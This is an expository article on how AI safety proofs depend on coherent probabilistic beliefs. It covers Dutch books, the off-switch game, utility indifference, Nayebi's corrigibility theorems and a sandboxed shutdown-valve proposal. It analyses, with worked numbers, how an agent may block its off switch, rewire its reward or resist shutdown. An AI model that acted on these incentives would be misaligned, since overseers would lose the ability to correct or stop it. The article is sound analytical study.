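# Safety guarantees that assume an AI's beliefs are probabilistically coherent

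## What are coherent beliefs, and why do safety proofs use them?

In AI research, a safety guarantee is a theorem that an AI system will behave safely, or will do so with some stated probability, if stated assumptions hold. Researchers have offered such theorems for systems that defer to people, learn what people value, or block harmful actions. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an early example, models a robot that does not know how much a person would gain from some action. The robot can take the action, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Under the model's assumptions, the robot never expects waiting to turn out worse than acting alone.

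Many of these theorems assume that the AI system has degrees of belief that obey the axioms of probability and change by Bayes' rule. Philosophers and statisticians call beliefs that obey the axioms coherent. The assumption of coherence is easy to miss because it is built into the notation P(X) for the system's degree of belief in X. If a real system's beliefs are incoherent, the theorem no longer applies to it. That doesn't mean the system is dangerous, but someone has to work out which parts of the guarantee still hold.

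### Credences and the rules they obey

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Take an assistant program that manages a user's files and might delete an old folder. It is unsure whether the user wants the folder gone, and unsure whether she will answer "yes" when asked. (She may misread the question, so a "yes" is good evidence but not proof.) Suppose it spreads its credence over the four possibilities like this:

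| | She answers "yes" | She answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants it deleted | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| She wants it kept | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

There are three probability axioms. First, no credence is negative. Second, a statement that has to be true gets credence 1. This is demanding because it covers every logical truth, including those nobody has proved. Third, when two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of their credences, as 0.45 and 0.15 make 0.60 in the top row. Credences are coherent when they fit at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes. The program doesn't need a credence for every statement, as long as the missing ones could be filled in without breaking an axiom.

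The conditional probability of A given E is P(A and E) divided by P(E). The probability that the user wants the folder deleted is therefore 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, given a "yes", and 0.15/0.50, or 0.3, given a "no". Conditionalization is the rule that on learning E, the new credence in A should equal the old credence in A given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as setting the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. A "yes" sets the "no" column to zero and doubles the "yes" column, leaving 0.9 and 0.1. These are the program's posterior, the distribution over hypotheses that comes from conditionalizing its prior on the data.

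The law of total probability works in the other direction, from the cases to the whole. P(X) is the sum, over every case z, of P(z) times P(X given z). Here that is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, the figure in the top right of the table. Proofs use this law constantly because it lets an author split a belief into cases, argue within each case, and combine the results.

The same sum is also the program's forecast of its own future credence. If it expects to conditionalize, it expects to hold 0.9 with probability one half and 0.3 with probability one half. The average is 0.6, its current credence. This is called the martingale property, which means that today's credence equals the credence one expects to hold after the next piece of evidence. A program that expected to end up at 0.8 on average should already hold 0.8. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, write the property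 as E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p, where b is the current credence and Δb the coming change. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) requires the property at every later step too, which makes the sequence of credences converge to a limit that can stand for the final belief.

Conditionalizing implies the martingale property, but a program can have the property without conditionalizing. A program that ignored all evidence would have it, because its credences would never change. The property also averages over possible future credences using the program's own probabilities, so a friend who knows the user well may still predict quite reliably whether the program's credence is about to rise or fall.

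### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

The best-known argument that credences should obey the probability axioms comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, and it is based on betting. Suppose an agent's credence in a statement is the price it regards as fair for a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. An agent with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A will pay 60 cents for a bet on each, or $1.20 in all. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not A is true. A set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own credences but together certain to lose money, is called a Dutch book. Credences of 0.4 in both A and not-A also allow a Dutch book, because a bookmaker can buy both bets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1.

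As stated in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), de Finetti's theorem is that credences in a finite list of events avoid every Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. Searching for a Dutch book is therefore a complete test of coherence. The degree of incoherence can be measured by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar of total stake. Against credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, a bettor who stakes fifty cents on each side makes ten cents for certain. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that this profit always equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, where distance means the largest gap on any single statement. The nearest coherent pair here is 0.5 and 0.5, a gap of 0.1 on each. The measure can be calculated without knowing whether A is true, which makes it useful for language models, whose forecasts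 Andrews and Sarkar find to be commonly incoherent.

A similar trick works across time. Suppose the file assistant plans to move to 0.7 on hearing "yes", when its own table calls for 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out a construction by the philosopher David Lewis, which goes as follows with these numbers. Before the user answers, the bookmaker sells the program three bets:

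- for 45 cents, a bet that pays $1 if she says "yes" and wants the folder deleted
- for 45 cents, a bet that pays 90 cents if she says "no"
- for 10 cents, a bet that pays 20 cents if she says "yes"

The program has paid $1. If she says "no", it collects 90 cents. If she says "yes", it collects 20 cents, and the bookmaker buys back the bet on deletion for 70 cents, which is now a fair price by the program's own probabilities. The program therefore gets back 90 cents and loses 10 cents whichever answer she gives.

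This argument needs more assumptions than the simple one. The bookmaker has to know the deviant rule in advance, and the possible pieces of evidence have to be mutually exclusive and cover every case. An agent that changes its credences without following any rule may therefore avoid a sure loss.

The Dutch book theorem shows that an agent with incoherent credences has a flaw in how it values its options, provided it values bets by those credences. The agent won't necessarily lose money, because it can refuse to bet, and a generous bookmaker could use the same credences to give it a sure profit. It also doesn't follow from the theorem that any actual system will be coherent.

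A second argument for coherence is based on accuracy rather than money. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) proves that, under any scoring rule that rewards honest reporting, every incoherent set of credences scores worse than some coherent set however the facts turn out, and no coherent set is beaten this way. For example, under squared error, credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A get a penalty of 0.52 whether A is true or false, while credences of 0.5 in each get 0.50.

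### Coherence is not calibration, accuracy or realizability

Coherent beliefs can still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150 percent. These credences fit a probability distribution that puts all its probability on a single absurd outcome. They are therefore coherent, and no bookmaker can build a Dutch book against the forecaster.

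A forecaster is calibrated if the claims she gives 70% come true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. She can be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose half the days in a town are dry. The barometer is high on half the days, and 80% of those are dry, compared with 20% of the rest. When asked each morning whether it will rain, the forecaster answers 0.5 from the long-run record. When asked whether it will stay dry, she checks the barometer and answers 0.8 or 0.2. All her answers match the frequencies. But on high-barometer days she gives 0.5 to rain and 0.8 to dry, which sum to 1.3. A bookmaker could sell her a $1 bet on each for 50 and 80 cents, pay out $1 whatever the weather, and keep 30 cents. A system that answers related questions in separate conversations can easily become incoherent in the same way.

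Accuracy is how close each answer is to the truth. It is often measured by average squared error, where lower is better. The forecaster's answers about rain score 0.25 and her answers about dry weather score 0.16, though both sets are calibrated. The barometer gives her information about the particular day, which the long-run record cannot.

Realizability is a different kind of property because it concerns the fit between the agent's hypotheses and the world. It requires the prior to give non-zero probability to the true hypothesis. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) shows that, under mild conditions, a coherent forecaster whose prior spreads over a family of models that includes the true one will almost certainly become calibrated in the long run. Without realizability, this guarantee no longer holds. Dawid's example is a forecaster who treats a sequence of 0s and 1s as tosses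 of a coin with unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. After r ones in n tosses, the forecaster gives the next toss a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) of being a one. If the sequence strictly alternates, the forecasts settle near 0.5 and look calibrated overall, but the digit after a one is never a one. More data won't help, because no hypothesis in the prior lets a digit depend on the previous one.

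Dawid's main theorem shows that a coherent forecaster who gets feedback after every forecast must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. If it has rained on only 20% of the days he gave a 30% chance of rain, and he lowers his next forecast to correct for this, he is no longer coherent. Coherence therefore makes a forecaster confident that he will be calibrated, but does not ensure that he will be. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence. It is also a reason to be wary of a safety proof that assumes coherence but little about the prior.

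### From credences to actions

Safety depends on what a system does, so the proofs also need a rule for turning credences into choices. The rule is nearly always to pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the action's average value across the possible outcomes, weighted by the credence in each. Suppose deleting the folder is worth +10 if the user wants it gone and −10 if she doesn't, and leaving it alone is worth 0. At a credence of 0.6 that she wants it gone, deletion has expected utility 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so the program deletes the folder.

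Some theorists think that a single number is too precise when there is little evidence. They instead represent beliefs by a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and call the resulting credences imprecise. If the program's credence that the user wants the folder deleted runs from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected utility of deletion runs from −2 to 4, and the program needs a further rule to choose, such as judging each action by its worst case. Imprecise credences are coherent, since every distribution in the set obeys the axioms, but they don't provide the single number that many proofs use.

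With this in hand it is possible to say how a system can fall short of what the proofs assume. Its credences may clash at one time, as 0.6 and 0.6 do. Its credences may be coherent before the evidence and coherent after it, and still change against Bayes' rule, as when the file assistant goes to 0.7 instead of 0.9. Or its actions may not follow from its stated credences: it reports 0.9 that the user wants the folder gone, has instructions to delete whenever the figure is above 0.8, and leaves the folder where it is. Andrews points out that a model with coherent probabilities and rational preferences could still fail to combine them. (Preferences can be incoherent in their own right, and then the agent is open to money pumps, sequences of trades that drain its funds.)

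If a program's credences at one time are inconsistent, it usually can't update them consistently either. Suppose the program reports 0.6 that the user will say "yes", although the entries in its "yes" column sum to 0.5. Its credence in deletion given a "yes" is then 0.75 if we divide by 0.6, or 0.9 if we divide by 0.5, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which to use.

When a system's actions disagree with its stated credences, it is hard to tell whether it acted badly on its belief or the stated number was never its belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes checking whether, among cases in which a model reports the same credence, its action still helps to predict the truth. If it does, the reported number cannot be the belief on which a rational agent was acting. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) instead decodes a belief from the model's internal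 representations and compares the model's action with the one that belief would favour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) suggests that even weaker models act as if they had degrees of belief, though not necessarily ones that they hold as probabilities, and that more capable models follow their stated numbers more closely.

### Why proofs want a single distribution

Dawid notes that a coherent agent has one joint probability distribution over everything it could observe, and that each of its forecasts is a conditional probability taken from that distribution. This is very convenient for theorists, because they can treat the agent's beliefs as one mathematical object and calculate what follows from them.

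For example, suppose the file assistant can delete the folder now, which is worth 2, or ask first, with "yes" and "no" equally likely. After a "yes" its credence is 0.9 and deletion is worth 8. After a "no" its credence is 0.3 and deletion is worth −4. By the law of total probability, the value of deleting now is the average of these cases, 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2. But a program that asks first would leave the folder alone after a "no" and get 0 instead of −4, so asking is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. Whatever the numbers, asking lets the program replace any bad case with something better, so if asking does no harm in itself, the program can't expect it to be worse than acting now. Much of the case for machines that defer to people rests on this argument. It needs coherence to split the present value into cases, conditionalization to set the credences in each case, and a program that acts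 on those credences when it makes the final choice. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the deference result in *The Off-Switch Game* needs an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will conditionalize.

Without coherence, the calculation can give more than one answer. For example, the program might have credence 0.6 that the user wants the folder deleted and 0.6 that she wants it kept. Say deletion is worth 10 if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't. Using the first credence and subtracting it from 1 to get the other, deletion has an expected value of 2. Starting from the second credence instead gives −2, and using both as stated gives 0. Whether the program should delete the folder, keep it, or be indifferent therefore depends on how someone phrases the question.

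Theorists know that coherence is an idealization, and there is a decent defence of using it. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the differences between the model and the system show what still needs explaining. That seems right for explanation, but a guarantee is more demanding because it must hold even where the approximation is poor. Neth observes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to rules like expected utility maximization.

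## How often do alignment proposals assume coherent beliefs?

Most alignment proposals that come with a proof assume coherent beliefs. Of the fourteen in the table below, nine assume that the AI system has a single probability distribution, and eight of those nine also assume that it updates by conditionalization. Five of those eight assume the ideal agent of decision theory, which also maximizes expected utility.

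The table includes proposals for which someone has stated a theorem or an explicit guarantee about how an AI system will behave, including theorems showing that a design can't work. Nearly every proof uses probabilities somewhere, but they are often the theorist's, so an entry is marked "yes" only if the assumption concerns the system's own beliefs or choices. Picking the best complete plan in advance counts as conditionalization, because an agent that does this will act at each step as if it had conditionalized. "Built in" means that, in the model, the agent starts with the true distribution or the true list of possibilities.

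| Proposal | Single distribution | Conditionalization | Expected utility | Realizability | Where the proof uses the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Splitting the value of acting by what the person would decide |
| Shutdown alignment in assistance games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Built in | Learning the person's values, then choosing by them |
| Utility indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Built in | Credences in "request" and "no request" sum to 1 |
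| Unriggable reward learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Martingale property of what the system expects to learn |
| Five-part utility for corrigibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Built in | Moving probability from acting to waiting |
| Bayesian harm bound | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The true theory's posterior grows with the data |
| Pessimistic agents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The true model's posterior rarely falls far |
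| Agreement without a common prior | Yes | Yes | No | Built in | Expectations follow an unbiased random walk |
| Thornley's shutdown theorems | Yes | No | In part | No | Ranking actions by the chances of their outcomes |
| Scientist AI | Target only | Target only | No | No | Defining which predictors are dangerous |
| Prover-estimator debate | No | No | Yes | No | Players choose the strategies that win |
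| Infra-Bayesian agents | No | No | No | Weakened | Worst case over a credal set |
| Shutdown instructability | No | No | No | No | Averages use the true probabilities |
| Shutdown safety valve | No | No | No | No | None |

In an assistance game, a robot serves a person's preferences without knowing them at first. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that such a robot will shut down whenever it should, provided it is certain of the person's values by the time it chooses. The harm bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) limits the true probability of harm by using a cautious but plausible theory. Scientist AI is a design for a predictor with no goals of its own. In the version presented in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the predictor only approximates a coherent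 posterior, and the theorem uses the exact posterior to judge how dangerous the predictor is. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves his theorems again in its own framework.

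Some guarantees avoid assuming coherent beliefs by describing the system's behavior directly. Carey and Everitt call a system shutdown instructable if it obeys every shutdown request, makes sure the person asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, and can always stop without doing harm. They prove that such a system has non-negative expected value for the person. The expectation uses the true probabilities, so the result holds regardless of what the system believes or whether it maximizes anything. Such a system is difficult to build because "worse" and "harm" depend on what the person really values.

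*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) goes further in this direction. It proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down and keeping it in a sandbox that only a fairly capable system could escape, with the shutdown button outside. Its informal theorem is that developers who do this will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities, provided that they test a moderately capable system first, this system breaks out and presses the button, and they stop there. None of these premises is about beliefs, but the second includes much of what a safety proof would ideally establish.

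### Utility indifference

Utility indifference is an early attempt to remove an agent's reasons for resisting shutdown. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in 2010, and Nate Soares and colleagues analysed it in *Corrigibility* (2015), which set out what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction. The agent has one utility function for its normal task and another that rewards shutting down. If a shutdown request arrives, it also gets a compensatory payment equal to

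E[normal utility | no request] − E[shutdown utility | request].

Suppose the normal task is worth 10 if no shutdown request comes, and shutting down is worth 2 if one does. Adding 8 to the value of shutting down makes both outcomes worth 10. If the agent has credence 0.7 in no request and 0.3 in a request, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (2 + 8) = 10. Any other pair of credences that sum to 1 gives the same result, so the agent gains nothing by making a request more or less likely.

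If the credences don't sum to 1, the agent may no longer be indifferent. Suppose its credences are 0.7 and 0.3 when it considers leaving the button alone, but 0.9 and 0.2 when it considers blocking it. Blocking now looks worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 11, compared with 10 for leaving the button alone. The agent has a reason to block the button only because its second pair of credences sums to 1.1. A designer could prevent this failure by asking the agent for one credence and subtracting it from 1 to get the other.

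A later variant, causal indifference, doesn't need the repair. The agent picks the plan that does best on the sum of two quantities: its normal utility supposing that no request comes, and its shutdown utility supposing that one does. Its credence in a request doesn't appear in the formula, so an error in that credence can't create an incentive. (The agent still needs credences to work out each of the two quantities.)

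Utility indifference has problems even for a coherent agent. Carey and Everitt note that the agent may build subagents that ignore shutdown requests, and that it has no reason to maintain equipment that only matters during a shutdown. Causal indifference deals with both problems, but neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the person properly informed. To prove that either method makes an agent shutdown instructable, Carey and Everitt have to assume that an indifferent agent will leave the person able to judge when to ask for shutdown.

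### Pessimistic agents

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent (2020) is Bayesian in its beliefs but not in its choices. It has a prior over models of the world and updates it by conditionalization. It then selects models in order of posterior probability until their combined probability passes a threshold, and judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts. When even the best plan looks poor, it hands control to a human mentor. With a high enough threshold, the agent will probably never cause an event of a given kind unless the mentor has already caused one.

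The proof works only if the agent always keeps the true model among those it considers. If the data come from the true model and the agent conditionalizes, there is at most a 5% chance that the true model's posterior will ever fall to a twentieth of its prior. So if the true model starts at 1%, it has at least a 95% chance of staying above 0.05% forever. As long as it does, an agent that keeps enough models to cover more than 99.95% of the probability will never drop it.

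This step fails if the true model had zero prior probability, and it can fail if the agent doesn't follow Bayes' rule. For example, an agent that overreacts to evidence by counting each observation twice can push the true model below the threshold after a fairly ordinary run of misleading observations. It would then judge plans by the worst case among models that don't include the true one. This protects the agent only from uncertainty among the models it keeps, so it can't make up for a bad method of choosing them.

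### Nayebi's corrigible agent

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts with a negative result about an agent that sees only part of its environment. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the states it might be in and maximizes total expected reward, discounted by a factor of γ per step. It can turn itself off, after which it gets no reward. It can also rewire itself to replace all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward. The reward function gives positive reward to some catastrophic states that people want to avoid.

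Nayebi proves that no single reward function can make such an agent meet five criteria taken from Soares and colleagues. The agent must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, not press it itself, create only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its job. But the agent prefers continuing to shutting down whenever continuing has positive expected reward, and it prefers rewiring its reward to doing its job. If the largest genuine reward is 1, the rewired reward is 2.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the job can yield at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, while rewiring yields 21. A similar argument uses a large reward that the agent reaches by passing through the catastrophic states.

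The proof treats each possible belief as a state in a larger decision problem, as is standard for agents that are coherent and conditionalize. But the negative result doesn't really depend on this step. Rewiring earns more than doing the job in every state, so an agent with incoherent credences would still choose it as long as it prefers options that are better in every case. Nayebi makes a related point by showing that the argument still works if the agent's full history replaces its belief.

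His replacement is an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities:

- deference: +1 for waiting for the person's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off
- switch access: a penalty for any change in how far the agent expects the off switch to work
- truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells the person is true, −1 otherwise
- caution: a penalty for changes in its expectations of various other quantities, meant to discourage irreversible actions
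- the task: a number between −B and B

The weights decrease in this order, with gaps large enough that the agent never sacrifices deference or honesty to do better at the task. The agent avoids the negative result because it is rewarded directly for deferring, and because the one-step game in which Nayebi proves exact corrigibility has no rewiring action. Having five utilities is not the reason, since their weighted sum is still a single number.

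To prove that the agent defers, Nayebi takes any plan that sometimes acts without approval and replaces those actions with waiting. Because probabilities sum to 1, any probability removed from the bad histories is added to the good ones, and he shows that this exchange always raises expected utility. The proof therefore uses coherence, but the conclusion holds without it. If B is 1 and the smallest caution penalty is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy his conditions. An agent that waits and tells the truth then scores at least 34 + 22 − 21 − 1 = 34 in every outcome, while an agent that acts or switches itself off scores at most −34 + 22 + 1 = −11. So no set of non-negative credences can make acting look better, whether or not they sum to 1.

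Incoherence matters more for the switch-access and caution penalties, because the agent calculates them by comparing its beliefs before and after an action. Under Nayebi's definition, the switch counts as working in every possible state, so a coherent agent always expects it to work. If an agent's credences sum to 1 before the action and 1.2 afterwards, it will record a change of 0.2 even though nothing has happened to the switch. With these weights, the resulting penalty is 4.6 points, which isn't enough to stop the agent from waiting, but larger errors might stop it.

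Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure for agents that have learned the five utilities imperfectly and plan imperfectly. The bound is C × (planning error + 4 × model error), where C depends on the weights. With the weights above, C is about 11, so if the sum in parentheses is 0.01, the probability of failure is at most about 11%. Planning error is the shortfall in expected utility compared with the best plan, so the bound also covers bad choices that come from incoherent credences. This makes it more useful for real systems than a guarantee that requires perfect coherence.

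The extension to many steps is much weaker. One condition is that the smallest caution penalty outweighs anything that could happen later. Because caution has a lower weight than deference, switch access and truthfulness, this can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. Designers of planning agents usually choose values close to 1. Nayebi suggests capping rewards to tighten the bound when γ is large.

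### Agreement without a common prior

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) also studies how much communication people and AI systems need to reach agreement. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian agents with the same prior must agree once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Nayebi argues that a common prior is unlikely even between two humans, and points out that assistance games implicitly assume one because the person and the robot share a distribution over starting states.

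*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a setting with N agents and M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and a function that scores each state from 0 to 1. The agents begin with different priors and announce the scores they expect. After each announcement, the listeners rule out any state in which the speaker would have said something else. The agents agree when, for every task, all their expectations are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

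Nayebi proves that they will get there after a number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term comes from constructing a common prior. Once the agents have conditioned on it, the martingale property means their expectations follow unbiased random walks, with steps of about ε. An unbiased walk between 0 and 1 can't take many steps of that size before reaching one end, which gives the second term. Without the martingale property, an agent's expectations could swing back and forth indefinitely. Nayebi therefore drops the common prior but keeps everything else that makes the agents Bayesian.

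Even ideal agents can need a very large amount of communication to agree. A task with thirty yes-or-no features has over a billion states, and D is the number of states. Some problems require at least about MN² log(1/ε) bits under any protocol, so Nayebi concludes that people should try to align AI systems with a small set of values. Agents with limited computing power do far worse. For two such agents that already share a prior, must agree only loosely on one task, and must be hard to tell apart from true Bayesians, his upper bound on the number of steps has more than ten trillion digits.

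Nayebi defends the idealization by arguing that if alignment is hard for perfect Bayesians, it can only be harder for real systems. This is reasonable for agents trying to pool what they know, but it isn't true of agreement in general. Two systems that ignore all evidence and always answer 0.5 agree immediately, though their agreement is worthless. The argument also doesn't support the positive theorem, since a proof that perfect Bayesians will agree doesn't guarantee that non-Bayesian systems will.

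### A purposive sample, and methods with no theorem

The sample deliberately combines prominent guarantees with several that are interesting because they avoid the assumption, so nine out of fourteen is not an estimate for the whole field. Natural additions to the sample would be *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models human oversight without relying on uncertainty about preferences, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which modifies an arbitrary goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. Some entries are also judgement calls, especially those for Thornley's theorems. Still, the assumption seems to be common and to appear in quite different kinds of guarantee.

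Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, offer something close to a survey. They examine whether alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions, but not which premises the techniques' proofs need. Their reasoning about correlated failures is still relevant. If ten independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases, but if their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail together in one case in ten. A developer who combines an off-switch design with a Bayesian harm guardrail may think of them as separate protections, but a single incoherent model could invalidate both proofs.

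Most of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai compare have no safety proof that incoherent beliefs could invalidate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements and use its scores to train the first. A related method replaces some or all of the human judgements with those of an AI system that follows written principles. These methods rely on other assumptions, such as that the raters can recognize good behaviour, but not on the model's credences being coherent. Nayebi observes that general provable guarantees are hard to obtain for such methods. Developers therefore have to judge the trained model by testing it, and they would also need to test whether its beliefs are coherent.

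## Will an AI with incoherent beliefs still let itself be switched off?

An AI system with incoherent beliefs may still let people switch it off, but the more confident it is that it is right, the less incoherence it takes to stop it from deferring. The off-switch game shows why, with a proof short enough to check line by line. It also shows that even some perfectly coherent systems have reason to avoid the switch.

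### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, describes a game between a person and a robot. The robot moves first and is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch and going ahead, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting. The person then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

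The robot's goal is to maximize the person's utility, but it has only a probability distribution over U, the action's utility to her. She knows U, though she can't write her preferences down as instructions. She allows the action exactly when U is at least 0.

Neth discusses an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, might book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking has an expected value of 10. If Rob defers to Alice by asking first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, Rob does nothing, which is worth 0. Deferring therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because deferring avoids a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 on average.

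The general proof works in the same way. By the law of total probability, the value of acting is

E[U] = P(U ≥ 0) × E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) × E[U | U < 0].

Deferring keeps the first term and replaces the second, which can't be positive, with 0. It therefore beats acting by the size of the second term and beats switching off by the size of the first. Neither advantage can be negative, and both are positive if the robot gives some credence to U being above 0 and some to U being below 0. This holds even if the robot is confident. Neth changes the range to −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking is now worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

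The robot defers because the person's choice depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], and the robot would do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off.

Another proof uses no probabilities. Whatever U is, deferring yields the larger of U and 0, so it is never worse than acting or stopping. Even a robot with wildly incoherent credences would defer if it noticed this and always avoided options that are sometimes worse than another and never better. But the argument requires a person who never makes mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. If the person might veto a good action, deferring is sometimes worse than acting, so the robot has to weigh the probabilities.

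Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the game to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They show that the robot needs only five numbers: the probability that U is at least 0, the average of U when it is and when it isn't, and the probability that the person chooses correctly in each case. It follows that deferring beats acting when

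P(U < 0) × P(she vetoes a bad action) × average loss > P(U ≥ 0) × P(she vetoes a good action) × average gain.

The left side is the loss she prevents, and the right side is the benefit she blocks.

### Good's theorem and its premises

*The Off-Switch Game* compares its result to a theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Suppose an agent can choose an act f now, or can first learn which of several events E is true and then choose. Good proved that

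Σ P(E) × max EU(f given E) ≥ max EU(f),

where the sum runs over the possible events, EU is expected utility, and each maximum is over the available acts. In words, the agent can't expect to do worse by learning first.

The proof generalizes the file assistant's case for asking first. The expected utility of the act that looks best now is the average of its expected utilities given each E. Whichever E the agent learns, it can still choose that act, and it will switch only to one that then looks better. So the average can't fall. The argument has five premises:

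1. The agent has a single coherent probability distribution. Otherwise the present value of an act need not equal the average of its values across the cases.
2. The agent maximizes expected utility, and is certain that it will do so after learning.
3. The agent is certain that it will conditionalize.
4. The evidence is free, so learning it changes neither the agent's options nor how much it values each outcome.
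5. The possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and the agent's choice of act has no bearing on which state of the world it is in.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out that the conclusion is false without such restrictions. Even a polite question can violate the fourth premise. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and that Rob could have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

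### Risk aversion, imprecise credences and self-doubt

Neth argues that real AI systems may well violate the second premise, because designers might want a system that gives extra weight to the worst outcome. Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, allows this. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less and the worst case counts for more.

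Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give an example with a hundred lottery tickets. A safe lottery pays $1,000 on every ticket. A risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. An agent with r(p) = p² values the risky lottery at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1, so it prefers the safe one. But if it learned that its ticket was between 1 and 11, it would value the risky lottery at (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and would switch. If it learned that its ticket was higher, both lotteries would pay the same. Finding out therefore amounts to taking the risky lottery, and the agent would rather not know. If two hotels had these payoffs, a risk-averse Rob would avoid asking Alice the question that would settle the matter. (An agent that could bind itself to a plan in advance would have no such problem, because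 it could find out and take the safe lottery anyway.)

Imprecise credences have a similar effect. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't hold for them under plausible decision rules. For example, suppose Rob has credence 0.6 that Alice would like the hotel, and booking is worth 10 if she would and −10 if she wouldn't, so its expected value is 2. Alice will answer truthfully with one of two words, but Rob has no idea which means "yes" and which means "no". Its credence that a given word means "yes" runs from 0 to 1, so after hearing either word, its credence that she would like the hotel also runs from 0 to 1. If Rob judges actions by their worst case, it will then do nothing and get 0, so by its present credences it does better to book without asking.

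Even a coherent expected utility maximizer that always conditionalizes can violate the third premise by doubting that it will conditionalize. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a rational agent should have some doubt about this. How an agent's credences will change is an empirical question, and a stroke or a hardware fault could change them in ways other than conditionalization. An AI system has a further reason for doubt because exact conditionalization is computationally intractable.

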